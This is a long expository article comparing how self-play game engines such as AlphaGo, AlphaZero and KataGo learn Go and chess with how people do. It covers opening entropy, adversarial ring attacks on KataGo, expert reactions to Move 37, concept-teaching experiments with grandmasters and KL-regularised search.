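Tree search doesn't easily make up for a network that misjudges ladders. A group needs two moves to advance one line diagonally, so a ladder that crosses twelve lines takes about 24 moves from each player. The search adds one position per simulation, so it needs at least 48 simulations on that single sequence to reach the capture, and it uses the same network to decide where to look.

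A beginner who has seen that the pattern repeats can look along the diagonal for a stone in the way instead of calculating 48 moves, and the same rule works anywhere on the board. Tian and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that convolutional networks lack the right inductive bias (a built-in tendency to learn some kinds of rule more easily than others) and memorise specific situations instead. KataGo's hand-made ladder input avoids the problem by giving the network the answer.

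### Opening, middle game and endgame

Tian and colleagues expected self-play to teach Go from the end of the game backwards. An untrained network gives the search no useful guidance, so the search is accurate only in the last few moves, where the real score determines the winner. What the network learns from those moves improves the search slightly earlier in the game, and this process repeats back to the first move.

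To check this, they split games into moves 1 to 60, 61 to 120 and 121 to 180, and measured how often each checkpoint agreed with the prototype and with professionals. Agreement on the opening lagged, as expected, but agreement on the two later stages rose at nearly the same rate, which a simple backward spread would not produce. They call the trend weak and trace the opening's lag to early overfitting, in which the network fitted a narrow set of games too closely before recovering.

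The stages may be too broad to show more. Go games often last well over 200 moves, so moves 121 to 180, which the researchers call the endgame, can still include middle-game fighting. The final levels of agreement are weak evidence about learning, because an opening position usually offers more reasonable moves than a late one.

People can learn an opening earlier than this, because a beginner can copy standard first moves from a book without understanding them. A self-play engine has nobody to copy, and it can't distinguish a good first move from a bad one until it evaluates the resulting positions well enough.

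### Chess: piece values first, then a burst of openings

AlphaZero's chess training fits that account. McGrath and colleagues estimate that its value network learned the importance of material between steps 10,000 and 30,000 of a million training steps, and that AlphaZero discovered standard openings between steps 25,000 and 60,000. It then refined its openings over hundreds of thousands of steps. Human beginners also learn about material first, as they are taught the values of the pieces in their first lessons.

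For about 25,000 steps, the policy network gave all 20 of White's possible first moves roughly equal probability. It then adopted 1.e4, the two-square advance of the king's pawn, within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of training. The combined probability of Black's four most familiar replies (1...c5, 1...c6, 1...e5 and 1...e6) rose from 20%, the share expected if all 20 replies were equally likely, to 80%. After 1.e4 e5, the network adopted both 2.d4 and 2.Nf3 but dropped 2.d4 almost at once. McGrath and colleagues suggest that a sound opening brings a tangible advantage only once the network has learned enough about piece values.

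The timing depends on the training settings. AlphaZero replaced the network that generated its games every 1,000 steps, and a faster or slower schedule would change when the burst happens. Within 250 steps, the program had used up the random games that started its training, so they did not cause the delay before the burst.

### AlphaZero's openings beside five centuries of human games

McGrath and colleagues compared AlphaZero's first moves with games from the ChessBase archive, the earliest played in Valencia in 1475. They measured the spread of choices by entropy:

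H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each first move. Raising 2 to the power H gives the number of equally likely moves that would have the same spread.

| Source of the first moves | Entropy (bits) | Equivalent number of moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after a million steps, three runs | 2.76, 2.81, 3.02 | 6.8, 7.0, 8.1 |
| Human games, 1400 to 1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
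| Top human games, end of the 20th century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

People began with an overwhelming preference for 1.e4 and broadened their repertoire, whereas AlphaZero began by giving all 20 first moves equal probability and then narrowed its choices. The contrast is real, but AlphaZero's narrowing follows from its starting point. Equal probabilities have the highest possible entropy, so training could only lower it.

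The end points are also hard to compare. AlphaZero's self-play adds random noise and sometimes samples its moves, which leaves some probability on every first move and raises the entropy of its first-move choices. The human figure for the years 1400 to 1800 rests on only 135 surviving games and pools the choices of many players, whereas each AlphaZero figure describes one network.

In the Ruy Lopez, White's bishop attacks a black knight on the third move. Players long considered the Berlin defence (3...Nf6) slightly worse for Black than challenging the bishop with a pawn (3...a6). Kramnik championed the Berlin at the top level, and it has since become highly fashionable. AlphaZero can come to favour it soon after mastering the basics. Two of four training runs gave the Berlin a probability of about 90%, but the other two gave 3...a6 between 86% and 89%.

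The runs differed only in their random starting point, and McGrath and colleagues see no major theoretical difference between the two replies. A researcher who had only one run might have reported that self-play skips a long-held human prejudice if it was a Berlin run, or that self-play agrees with tradition if it was not. Any claim that an engine's order of learning is unlike people's needs several runs, because the runs may differ from each other as much as they differ from people.

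### Kramnik's reading of successive checkpoints

Kramnik also assessed AlphaZero's play early in its training. McGrath and colleagues played each checkpoint from 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps against the next one in the series, and gave him a random sample of 100 games from each pairing. He wrote his assessment before seeing their other measurements.

He found that the 16,000-step version had a crude sense of material and lost by making bad exchanges. By 32,000 steps, AlphaZero had a solid grasp of material, but it overestimated its own attacks and underestimated its opponent's. The 64,000-step version judged king safety better in unbalanced positions and seemed somewhat stronger in every respect. At 128,000 steps, it was much better at judging which attacks would work. It sometimes accepted a piece its opponent had sacrificed for an attack, defended, and won with the extra material.

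The order Kramnik found agrees with the formulas that McGrath and colleagues fitted to the value network, in which material gained weight before king safety. Kramnik was one of the researchers, so he isn't an outside judge, but he used a different method.

He also remarked that tactical skill (finding short forcing sequences that win material or give mate) seemed to come before positional skill. To test this, the researchers played 1,000 games from ten sharp openings and another 1,000 from ten quiet ones for each pair of checkpoints.

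| Later checkpoint against earlier | Elo gain, sharp openings | Elo gain, quiet openings |
|---|---|---|
| 64,000 steps against 32,000 | 365 | 343 |
| 128,000 steps against 64,000 | 152 | 123 |

The gains are a little larger in the sharp openings. The games are not independent, since each set has only ten openings, but even if they were, the first gap would be only slightly more than one standard error and the second about two and a half. Quiet openings also produced more draws (58% against 34% in the later pairing), which can make a difference in skill look smaller. McGrath and colleagues call the evidence circumstantial.

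The proposed explanation for the learning order is that early in training the policy network spreads its probability over many moves, so the search stays shallow. Shallow search can find a quick tactic, but the benefits of good play in quiet positions appear many moves later. The same explanation would apply to people, since beginners also can't look far ahead.

### A weakness no strong human shares

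An engine can become far stronger than any person without ever learning some skills. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a program trained only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The program gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around a small group, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late.

The attacker won 72% of its games even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, far more than it needs to outplay the best professionals. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs. Human experts learned its strategy from its games and used it to beat several strong Go programs without computer help.

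This is surprising because an idealised form of self-play provably converges to play that no opponent can exploit. Real self-play is more limited. Both sides misjudge the ring in the same way, so neither tries to capture it. The position therefore rarely arises, and the mistake seldom loses a training game. A match rate would probably not reveal the weakness either, if such rings are as rare in human games.

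KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of self-play games from ring positions, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. This worked against the known attack. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the May 2023 network, playing without search, beat the original attacker in 94% of games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers against the improved networks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The table also includes one figure, 27%, from the summary *Beyond the Board*.

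| Network under attack | Defence | Attacker's win rate | Positions KataGo searched per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 97% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2023 | ring positions in self-play | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | the same, for longer | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | the same, for longer | 27% | 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | the same, with newer attacks added | 56% | 65,536 |
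| Researchers' own version | nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |

The rates don't form a trend because the attackers had different amounts of training, but they show that every defended network remained beatable. In the nine-round experiment, the final network rarely lost to attackers it had trained against. A new attacker, with less than 5% of the network's compute, beat it in 81% of games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096.

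All the attackers in that experiment relied on a ring, but they varied its size, its position and the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues say that people find these differences subtle and can defend against each version about equally easily, whereas what the network learned from one version transferred poorly to the next. Ladders show a similar pattern if Tian and colleagues are right that the network memorises cases, since an amateur learns one idea and applies it to every shape.

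The newest KataGo network in these tests is from May 2024, so they leave open whether later networks have closed the gap.

### Whether network design explains the gaps

All these differences might come from the kind of network rather than from self-play. A reader of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* raised this possibility about the rings, pointing out that every vulnerable program used convolutions and that extra training seemed only to move the weakness around. KataGo's developer similarly suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local method for deciding whether a group is alive, and that this method might fail on large groups.

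Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a network in which every part of the board can exchange information with every other part in a single layer. The program learned only from self-play. Searching 32,768 positions per move, it won two of three games against professionals, and *Adversarial policies in Go* describes it as "just shy of superhuman".

The transformer had the same weakness, so convolution is not necessary for it. After further training, the original attacker beat the transformer in 78% of games, even when the transformer searched 65,536 positions per move. Before that training, the attacker had never faced a transformer and was too weak to beat amateurs, but it still won 2.5% of games at a lower search setting. The transformer also misjudged rings on an 11-by-11 board, where distance is less of an obstacle.

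Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because an opponent that reasons exactly as the program does gives it little reason to explore. Their experiment can't confirm this, since it changed the network but kept the training method. They also cite a result that is weak evidence against it. Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a hybrid of convolution and transformer on recorded games by engines and people, not on its own self-play. The hybrid was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable to ring positions. However, many of the recorded games came from engines that may share the weakness, so the result doesn't rule out self-play as a cause.

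For ladders, the network's design is a stronger explanation, but none of these studies tested it. Testing it would mean giving the ladder positions to a convolutional network trained on human games and to a self-play transformer. If the human-trained network also failed, convolution would be the likelier cause, and if only the self-play networks failed, self-play would be.

What a network learns from, and not only its design, affects which moves it prefers. Silver and colleagues compared AlphaGo Zero with a human-trained network of the same design, and the human-trained network matched professionals' moves more often.

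## Using expert judgments of surprising engine moves

A match rate counts all disagreements between an engine and a person equally. A strong player can often tell whether the engine's move is an ordinary alternative or something they would never have considered. Commentators make this judgment all the time, usually by saying "no human would play that". Its value as evidence depends a lot on when the expert makes it and what they already know.

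### Move 37

In the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, in March 2016, AlphaGo's move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone to hold it down. Dean (2026) recounts in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that the commentators agreed almost unanimously that no human would play it. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game. The Korean newspaper 경향신문 (Kyunghyang Shinmun) reports in *‘알파고 아버지’가 꼽은 전설의 수 ‘37수’* (2026) that some observers first took the move for a mistake.

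Dean's account follows the documentary *AlphaGo*, whose makers chose their clips after they knew who had won, so a commentator who found the move unremarkable was less likely to appear. In the film, Lee says he had thought of AlphaGo as a probability calculator until this move convinced him it was creative. He was describing what he had expected from a program, and didn't claim that no person could have played the move.

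Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October, was also watching. He didn't know what to make of the move at first, but after about ten seconds he saw how it worked with the 18 black stones already on the board. His reaction is useful because it came before the result of the game was known. But he wasn't an independent judge, because he had spent the months since his loss advising AlphaGo's developers.

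Fan's ten seconds also show that a professional who would not have chosen Move 37 could still see its point almost at once. Move 37 may therefore be "unhuman" in the sense that people don't choose it, but not in the sense that they can't understand it.

### What one in ten thousand means

According to Google's post after the match, there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play Move 37. Like Maia's estimates, this figure came from a model of human moves, in this case AlphaGo's own network, which had been trained on experts' moves.

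AlphaGo's search also used these probabilities to decide which moves to look at. Under AlphaGo Zero's search formula, a move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 gets an exploration bonus 3,000 times smaller than an equally visited move with a probability of 30%. AlphaGo's search must have rated the positions after Move 37 highly to choose it despite its low probability. AlphaGo had learned to evaluate positions from millions of positions in games against itself, so self-play probably contributed to the choice.

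Even a good model can give a move a lower probability than random play would, because it gives nearly all its probability to a handful of moves. At that point the board had 325 empty points, so a player who placed stones at random would have chosen this one about 30 times as often as the model predicted. Google's post doesn't report how often people play moves to which the model gives such a low probability, and without that check the figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The figure also describes the players whose games the network learned from, who weren't necessarily Lee's closest rivals.

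Google Arts & Culture states that no experienced player would ever have played Move 37. This goes further than the estimate of one in ten thousand, because people play so many moves that some this unlikely should occur.

### Move 78

Lee lost the first three games. In the fourth, his move 78 impressed the commentators and AlphaGo replied badly. WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as saying that the value network put AlphaGo's chance of winning at around 70% at move 79 and that the estimate didn't collapse until move 87. AlphaGo later resigned.

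Google's post also gives Move 78 a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, and Google DeepMind's page on AlphaGo repeats that figure for both Move 37 and Move 78. Lee Sedol played Move 78, so a very low probability from a human-move model is not enough by itself to show that a move is unhuman.

The reason is partly arithmetic. Suppose that a perfectly accurate human-move model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to each of 100 odd moves in a typical position. The chance that a person plays one of the hundred is then 1%. A player who makes 120 moves in a game would play about one such move per game, and two human players would produce about 12 in a five-game match. These figures are invented, but the same thing happens with any large set of unlikely options. People singled out Moves 37 and 78 after seeing them, so the probability of those exact moves makes it seem less likely than it was that some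 move like them would be played.

A rate avoids this problem. A researcher can choose a threshold, such as 1 in 1,000, and calculate:

rare-move ratio = share of the engine's moves below the threshold / share of human moves below the threshold

The shares of engine moves and human moves below the threshold have to come from the same positions. If the shares are 3% for the engine and 1% for humans, the ratio is 3. The human rate would then explain about a third of the engine's rare moves, and only the excess is a sign of unhuman play. The human share can also be used to check the model, because it should equal the total probability that the model gives to moves below the threshold.

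An unlikely move is also not necessarily a good one. AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games with KataGo, reviewed the game in *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) and found that KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead after Move 78. This is one engine's evaluation, but it suggests that the move won because AlphaGo replied poorly. According to the Korean site beSUCCESS, AlphaGo's lead researcher, David Silver, said after the game that because AlphaGo improves through self-play, it is hard to predict where the holes in its knowledge are, and a strong player might push it into one.

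### What the remark is worth

An expert's comment that "no human would play that" is evidence that an engine played the move only if the expert says this more often about engine moves than about human ones. Suppose an expert who doesn't know who played each move says it about 12% of engine moves and 3% of human moves. If half the moves in the test come from an engine, a move the expert says this about has an 80% chance of being the engine's.

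For Move 37, only the first half of this comparison exists. Nobody counted how often the same commentators would have described professionals' moves the same way, and they could hardly have done so in a live match, where they knew which player was human. Lee's Move 78 also surprised experts and had the same estimated probability, but they described it differently because a human had played it, and it became known as "God's Touch".

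Experts can also mistake an engine's play for a human's. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* describes the second game of Garry Kasparov's 1997 match against Deep Blue, in which the computer built up a positional advantage and then denied him any counterplay. This astonished him and other grandmasters. Kasparov accused IBM of cheating and maintained the charge for nearly 20 years. The obvious way to cheat was to get help from a strong player, so he was in effect complaining that the machine had played too much like a person. Both reactions measure how far a move is from what the expert expects of a machine, and that expectation changes over time.

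The result of the game also influences how experts judge a move. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, Hassabis (2016) wrote that an early move by AlphaGo in game five "looked like a mistake" but may have been creative and effective. He wrote this after AlphaGo had won. If it had lost, "mistake" would have been the natural description. Move 37 was similarly seen as an apparent error at first and later as a masterpiece.

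Later recollections are even weaker evidence. For the tenth anniversary in March 2026, Hassabis chose Move 37 as the moment that showed AlphaGo could go beyond imitating human experts. Lee spoke at the hotel where the match was played, but the remarks quoted in the newspaper's column *‘이세돌 78수’ 대 ‘알파고 37수’* ("Lee Sedol's Move 78 versus AlphaGo's Move 37") are about people now working with AI on problems they could not solve alone, not how the moves looked in 2016.

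A better way to collect these judgments would be to run a small experiment:

1. Take positions from little-known games between strong players and let the engine choose a move in each. Keep the positions where the engine and the human disagree.
2. Show the expert either the human's move or the engine's, chosen at random, without names, dates, results or later moves.
3. Ask for the probability that the move came from the engine, before the expert sees any computer analysis. Ask separately how good the move is and whether the expert can explain it.
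4. Include enough human moves that a human-move model rates as very unlikely, so that experts can't succeed just by calling every odd move the engine's.
5. Score each answer by the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which is 1 for an engine move and 0 for a human one.

An expert who is 90% sure that a move came from the engine scores 0.01 if it did and 0.81 if it didn't. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, so a useful expert has to average less than that. The expert also has to beat a human-move model that answers the same questions, or the model could do the job with less effort. A few famous moves are far too few for the test, though it doesn't have to be enormous. With 100 moves of each kind, the gap between 12% and 3% in the earlier example is only about two and a half standard errors.

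Kramnik's reading of AlphaZero's checkpoints wasn't blind in this way, because he knew whose games they were.

### Alien, or more human than Stockfish

In May 2017, DeepMind released 55 games that a version of AlphaGo had played against itself. Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* collected reactions that October. Shi Yue, a top Chinese professional, said the games were how he imagined Go in the far future. Michael Redmond, an American professional who had studied them for four months, found "some inhuman element" in them. He thought that human knowledge is most useful at the sides and corners, and that AlphaGo finds impressive moves in the centre because it is less biased toward those areas.

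Redmond also said the games were hard for him because people learn Go through stories about what each move is for, and he couldn't attach a story to some of AlphaGo's opening moves. This suggests that by "alien" he partly meant that he couldn't explain the moves. He didn't think every strange move was brilliant, and he suspected that people might still handle some well-studied corner sequences better than AlphaGo.

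None of these judgments were blind. Also, a game between two copies of one engine soon reaches positions that no two human players would produce, and a professional might find a human's move in such a position as hard to explain as the engine's. Showing experts the engine's moves in positions from human games would avoid this second problem.

Opinions about AlphaZero's chess were more divided. In 2017 Hassabis described its play as almost alien, unlike that of a human or a conventional program. Others found it more human than Stockfish because of its selective search or its dynamic style. The match rates support the second view, since the strongest Leela matched more human moves than any version of Stockfish in the same tests. This evidence is indirect, because Leela isn't AlphaZero and the players in those tests were far weaker than the grandmasters who gave these opinions.

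Both opinions can be right. An engine could choose ordinary moves in 98% of positions and astonishing ones in the other 2%. The astonishing moves would barely affect its match rate, but a commentator would talk mostly about them.

### Ideas that AlphaZero has and grandmasters lack

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that people might not have. They then tested whether grandmasters could learn these concepts, rather than only asking for their impressions. A revised version of the paper appeared in PNAS in 2025.

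They represented a concept as a direction in the network's activations, meaning a list of weights v, one for each activation. To find one, they compared two lines of play from the same position. AlphaZero's search preferred one and rejected the other. If a concept explains the preference, its score should be higher along the preferred line, so they looked for the smallest set of weights that satisfied this condition:

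minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … so that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at each step of the two lines

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations after the same number of moves in the preferred and rejected lines, and v · z is their weighted sum. If a layer's three activations are (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) in the preferred line and (0.4, 0.3, 0.5) in the rejected one, the weights (1, 0, 0) give scores of 0.9 and 0.4, so the first activation alone accounts for the choice. Weights of zero would also satisfy the condition as written, so the procedure presumably requires some minimum gap or scale. When AlphaZero's plan was to prevent something, the inequality was reversed. The procedure left out pairs of lines that the search rated almost equally, because the choice between them could have been arbitrary.

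The method worked on known concepts. In one late layer, directions fitted to labelled examples also fit 99% of new cases for concepts about individual pieces and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. When Schut and colleagues strengthened directions for strategic themes inside the network, AlphaZero's policy network solved more puzzles on those themes, so it appears to use these directions.

To find unfamiliar concepts, they started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo apart, chose different moves, and then applied two filters.

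The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an early checkpoint that agreed with the final AlphaZero on fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions, trained it on some of the examples, and tested it on the rest. A concept passed only if this training improved the checkpoint's choices. As a control, they trained the checkpoint on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. They eliminated 97.6% of the concepts for lack of a suitable checkpoint to train.

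The second filter tested for novelty. They recorded the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if activation patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its direction more accurately than those from the human games could. This removed another 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

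The novelty filter compares two samples of games, so it can't show that no grandmaster has ever had the idea. In the layer used most, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and those from human games in 7,857, a difference of about 5%. All of these measurements also rely on AlphaZero's own network, which learned from games like AlphaZero's and may represent them in more detail than human games.

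### Teaching four grandmasters

The study's four participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but without any name or explanation for the concept. Finally, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Schut and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published scores are anonymous:

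| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One puzzle illustrates the unfamiliar ideas. A grandmaster playing White developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to attack a knight, provoking Black into chasing the bishop away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Provoking a weakness like this is a familiar idea. The new idea was a possible continuation several moves later, in which White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight and then continues developing. White is better in that line if Black's pawn has advanced but losing if it hasn't. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever" after seeing the analysis.

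All four players improved, but the evidence is weaker than the published statistics suggest. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. Performance rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, with a total gain of 11 puzzles. If each concept counts once, any whole-number changes that match these results have a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, not seven as the published figure implies. If performance on each concept had been equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur about 11% of the time.

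The study also had no control group. Schut and colleagues compared concept puzzles with random AlphaZero positions when teaching the network, but they didn't do the same with the grandmasters. A grandmaster who has just seen a dozen strange solutions may learn that the answer in this test is usually the strange move. The researchers acknowledge this but point out that grandmasters already look for unobvious ideas routinely. They also acknowledge that some puzzles may have been harder than others. Teaching half of the players with random AlphaZero positions would show how much of the gain came from the concepts. Swapping the two sets of puzzles between players would control for differences in difficulty.

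Scoring grandmasters by whether they choose AlphaZero's move also gives them no credit for finding an equally good alternative. In the final round, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose something else. Schut and colleagues suggest that the players fell back on more familiar strategies. The researchers also point out that people have limited time and energy and face opponents who make mistakes. People often simplify a winning position to reduce risk, whereas AlphaZero's training gives it no reason to hurry. So even when an expert says that no human would play a move, a person might have found it and rejected it for practical reasons.

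Schut and colleagues deliberately selected positions that were likely to contain unfamiliar ideas, so the 25% agreement before teaching doesn't mean that AlphaZero is much less humanlike than Leela, which has a match rate of 46%. Agreement rose to 47% after teaching. If even part of that rise came from learning the concepts, some of AlphaZero's unhuman moves are ones that people had not yet learned to consider.

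### How professional Go changed after AlphaGo

Something similar happened among professional Go players on a much larger scale. By October 2017, professionals were trying AlphaGo's early 3-3 invasion in tournaments, although Nextgov reported that they weren't yet winning consistently with it and perhaps didn't know how to follow it up.

Shin, Kim and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021 in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023). They used a superhuman Go program to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's alternatives. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played previously unseen moves more often, and these moves became associated with better decisions.

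*Computers and chess masters* summarises two other studies that make it more likely that the programs caused the improvement. In the first, the quality of decisions was fairly stable until a free deep-learning engine came out in 2017. The gain passed half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two points in less than two years, with younger players gaining more. In the second, Korean players who had no access to such an engine during their military service didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. Military service may have limited their practice in other ways, but the contrast is hard to explain if professionals were simply getting better over time.

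Human moves have also become more like the engines'. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes earlier work that replayed 300 years of human games with a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Human moves matched the program's more often over the centuries, with a steep rise after 2017. The gradual rise suggests that people were approaching some of the same moves without help, though the increase after 2017 probably includes copying.

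The change was much smaller in the first moves of the game. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, tracked how the distribution of the first two moves changed from year to year in 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. The rate of change jumped in 2018, then returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. Moves 3 to 5 showed a similar spike. No new families of openings appeared. In the early 1930s, by contrast, young professionals introduced many radical ones, though most later died out. Beheim suggests that human and computer play were already converging.

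These results are consistent with each other if the engines mainly changed what professionals do after the first few moves. Shin and colleagues' novelty measure can detect a new way of continuing a corner sequence on move 20, but Beheim's measure can't.

Beheim also describes how an expert's opinion can change what counts as a human move. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, one White reply in the opening was becoming more popular and had a respectable win rate. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the century, called it poor, and it vanished from professional play soon afterwards. A human-move model trained only on later games would give it almost no probability, although professionals had been playing it a few years before.

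### Which years to compare with

A human-move model describes the players of a particular period, so a researcher has to choose the period that fits the question. To test whether self-play leads an engine away from what people had worked out for themselves, a researcher should use professional games from before March 2016, as the ELF OpenGo comparison did. Using games from 2018 onwards would instead measure how closely the engine resembles players who have studied with engines.

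Testing a checkpoint on games from both periods is better still. If it matches 46% of professional moves from 2011 to 2015 and 52% from 2020 to 2024, the 6-point difference comes from changes in the human games, since the checkpoint is the same in both tests. This assumes that the positions are equally predictable, which can be checked by training a network on human games from each period and measuring how well it predicts moves from that period.

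The same comparison works for single moves. KataGo's human-imitation network has a year setting, so it can estimate how likely people were to play an engine's move in 2015 and several years later. A move that goes from 0.1% to 20% was unhuman only by the standards of 2015. A move that stays at 0.1% is a better candidate for something people don't play, either because they haven't understood it or because they have tried it and prefer something else.

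Chess has no equally clear cutoff date, because programs were superhuman well before people played the Lichess games that researchers use to model human moves. Using only games from before December 2017 excludes AlphaZero's influence but not that of earlier engines. Older tournament games were less influenced by engines, but they include few club players and provide much less data.

Both human play and experts' sense of what looks human have changed. A professional judging a move in 2026 has probably studied with engines for years and may find Move 37 quite natural. A blind test with today's professionals therefore measures what seems unhuman to them, and a researcher who wants the 2015 standard has to get it from games of that time.

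## Training for strength while staying close to human play

The first AlphaGo was trained on human moves and then trained to win. Language models go through a similar sequence, so they are more comparable to programs like this than to AlphaZero. How much such a program keeps of what it learned from human moves depends on how the later training or search treats it.

### AlphaGo's two policy networks

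Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained a 13-layer policy network on 30 million positions from the KGS server, until it predicted 57.0% of expert moves. They then copied it and improved the copy by having it play earlier versions of itself. They chose the opponents at random from a pool so that the network would not adapt too closely to one of them. Training changed the network's parameters ρ in proportion to

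z · ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂ρ

for each move a that the network had played in position s. Here z is +1 if the network won the game and −1 if it lost. Every move in a won game became more likely, and every move in a lost game less likely. Over many games, good moves gained because they appeared in more wins than losses. People influenced this stage only through the starting parameters.

After reinforcement learning, the network won more than 80% of its games against the original, a gap of about 240 Elo. Without using any search, it also won 85% of games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. An earlier network by Maddison and colleagues, which learned only from human games, had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

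Yet AlphaGo played better when the weaker, human-trained network guided its search than when the network strengthened by reinforcement learning did. The researchers write that this is "presumably" because people choose a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning optimises for the single best one. If the human-trained network gives the best move a probability of 20% and the reinforced network gives it 1%, the move's exploration bonus is 20 times larger with the human-trained network, so the search is much more likely to find it. The researchers describe no test of this explanation in the paper's main text. One way to test it would be to spread out the reinforced network's probabilities before the search.

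The reinforced network still contributed to the final program, because Silver and colleagues used its self-play games to train the value network. This worked better than basing the value network on the human-trained player. They took 30 million positions, each from a different game, because a value network trained on whole KGS games had memorised the results. That network's squared error was 0.19 on its training games and 0.37 on new ones, compared with 0.226 and 0.234 for the network trained on self-play positions. The finished AlphaGo used the human-trained network to suggest moves and the value network to judge many of the resulting positions.

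### A human start against a random one

AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from training on human data and used hand-designed features. It beat the strongest professionals 60–0 in online games, so starting from human data didn't keep it at a human level. In the tournament that Silver and colleagues ran between their programs, Master was rated 4,858 and AlphaGo Zero 5,185. Under the Elo formula, that 327-point gap gives Zero an expected score of 87%, and Zero won their 100-game match 89–11.

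Human knowledge evidently gave Master no lasting advantage. It is less clear that this knowledge held Master back, because Master differed from Zero in both its features and its starting point, and the comparison involves only one program of each kind. The ratings also don't show whether Master stayed closer to human play.

Diplomacy gives more direct evidence on that point. It is a board game in which seven players command armies and fleets and reveal their orders at the same time. Winning usually takes help from other players, even in the version without messages. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested two strong programs that earlier researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. The one trained from scratch matched 29.1% of human orders, and the one that started from human data matched 37.8%. Both predicted human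 play poorly compared with a network that only imitated people. Starting from human data appears to have helped, although the programs also differed in other ways. It did not keep the second program close to human play.

One remedy is to penalise departures from the human starting point during training. Jacob and colleagues cite AlphaStar, which reached expert level at the video game StarCraft II. Its self-play training started from networks that had learned from human games, and its objective penalised moving away from them. The stated purpose was to help exploration and keep a variety of strategies.

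### The formula for staying close

Jacob and colleagues applied the same kind of penalty while the program was choosing its move. They call the method KL-regularised search, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If τ is the human prior, meaning a human-move model's probabilities, and π is the program's own policy, the divergence is

D(π ‖ τ) = the sum over moves a of π(a) · ln(π(a) / τ(a))

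It is zero when the two agree and grows as the program puts more probability on moves that people rarely play. The program looks for the policy with the highest value after a penalty:

average value of the chosen moves − λ · D(π ‖ τ)

The solution multiplies each human probability by a factor that depends on the value Q of the move:

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

With a very large λ, the program simply follows the human prior. As λ approaches zero, it chooses the move with the highest value.

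Suppose people play one move 60% of the time and another 10% of the time, and that search gives them values of 0.50 and 0.70. At λ = 0.5, the first move gets a weight of 0.6 × e^(0.50/0.5) = 1.63 and the second 0.1 × e^(0.70/0.5) = 0.41. The first move's share is 1.63 / (1.63 + 0.41), or about 80%. Considering only these two moves, the shares change with λ as follows:

| λ | Human favourite | Stronger move | Average value | Divergence from the human prior |
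|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 86% | 14% | 0.53 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 55% | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| 0.05 | 10% | 90% | 0.68 | 1.45 |

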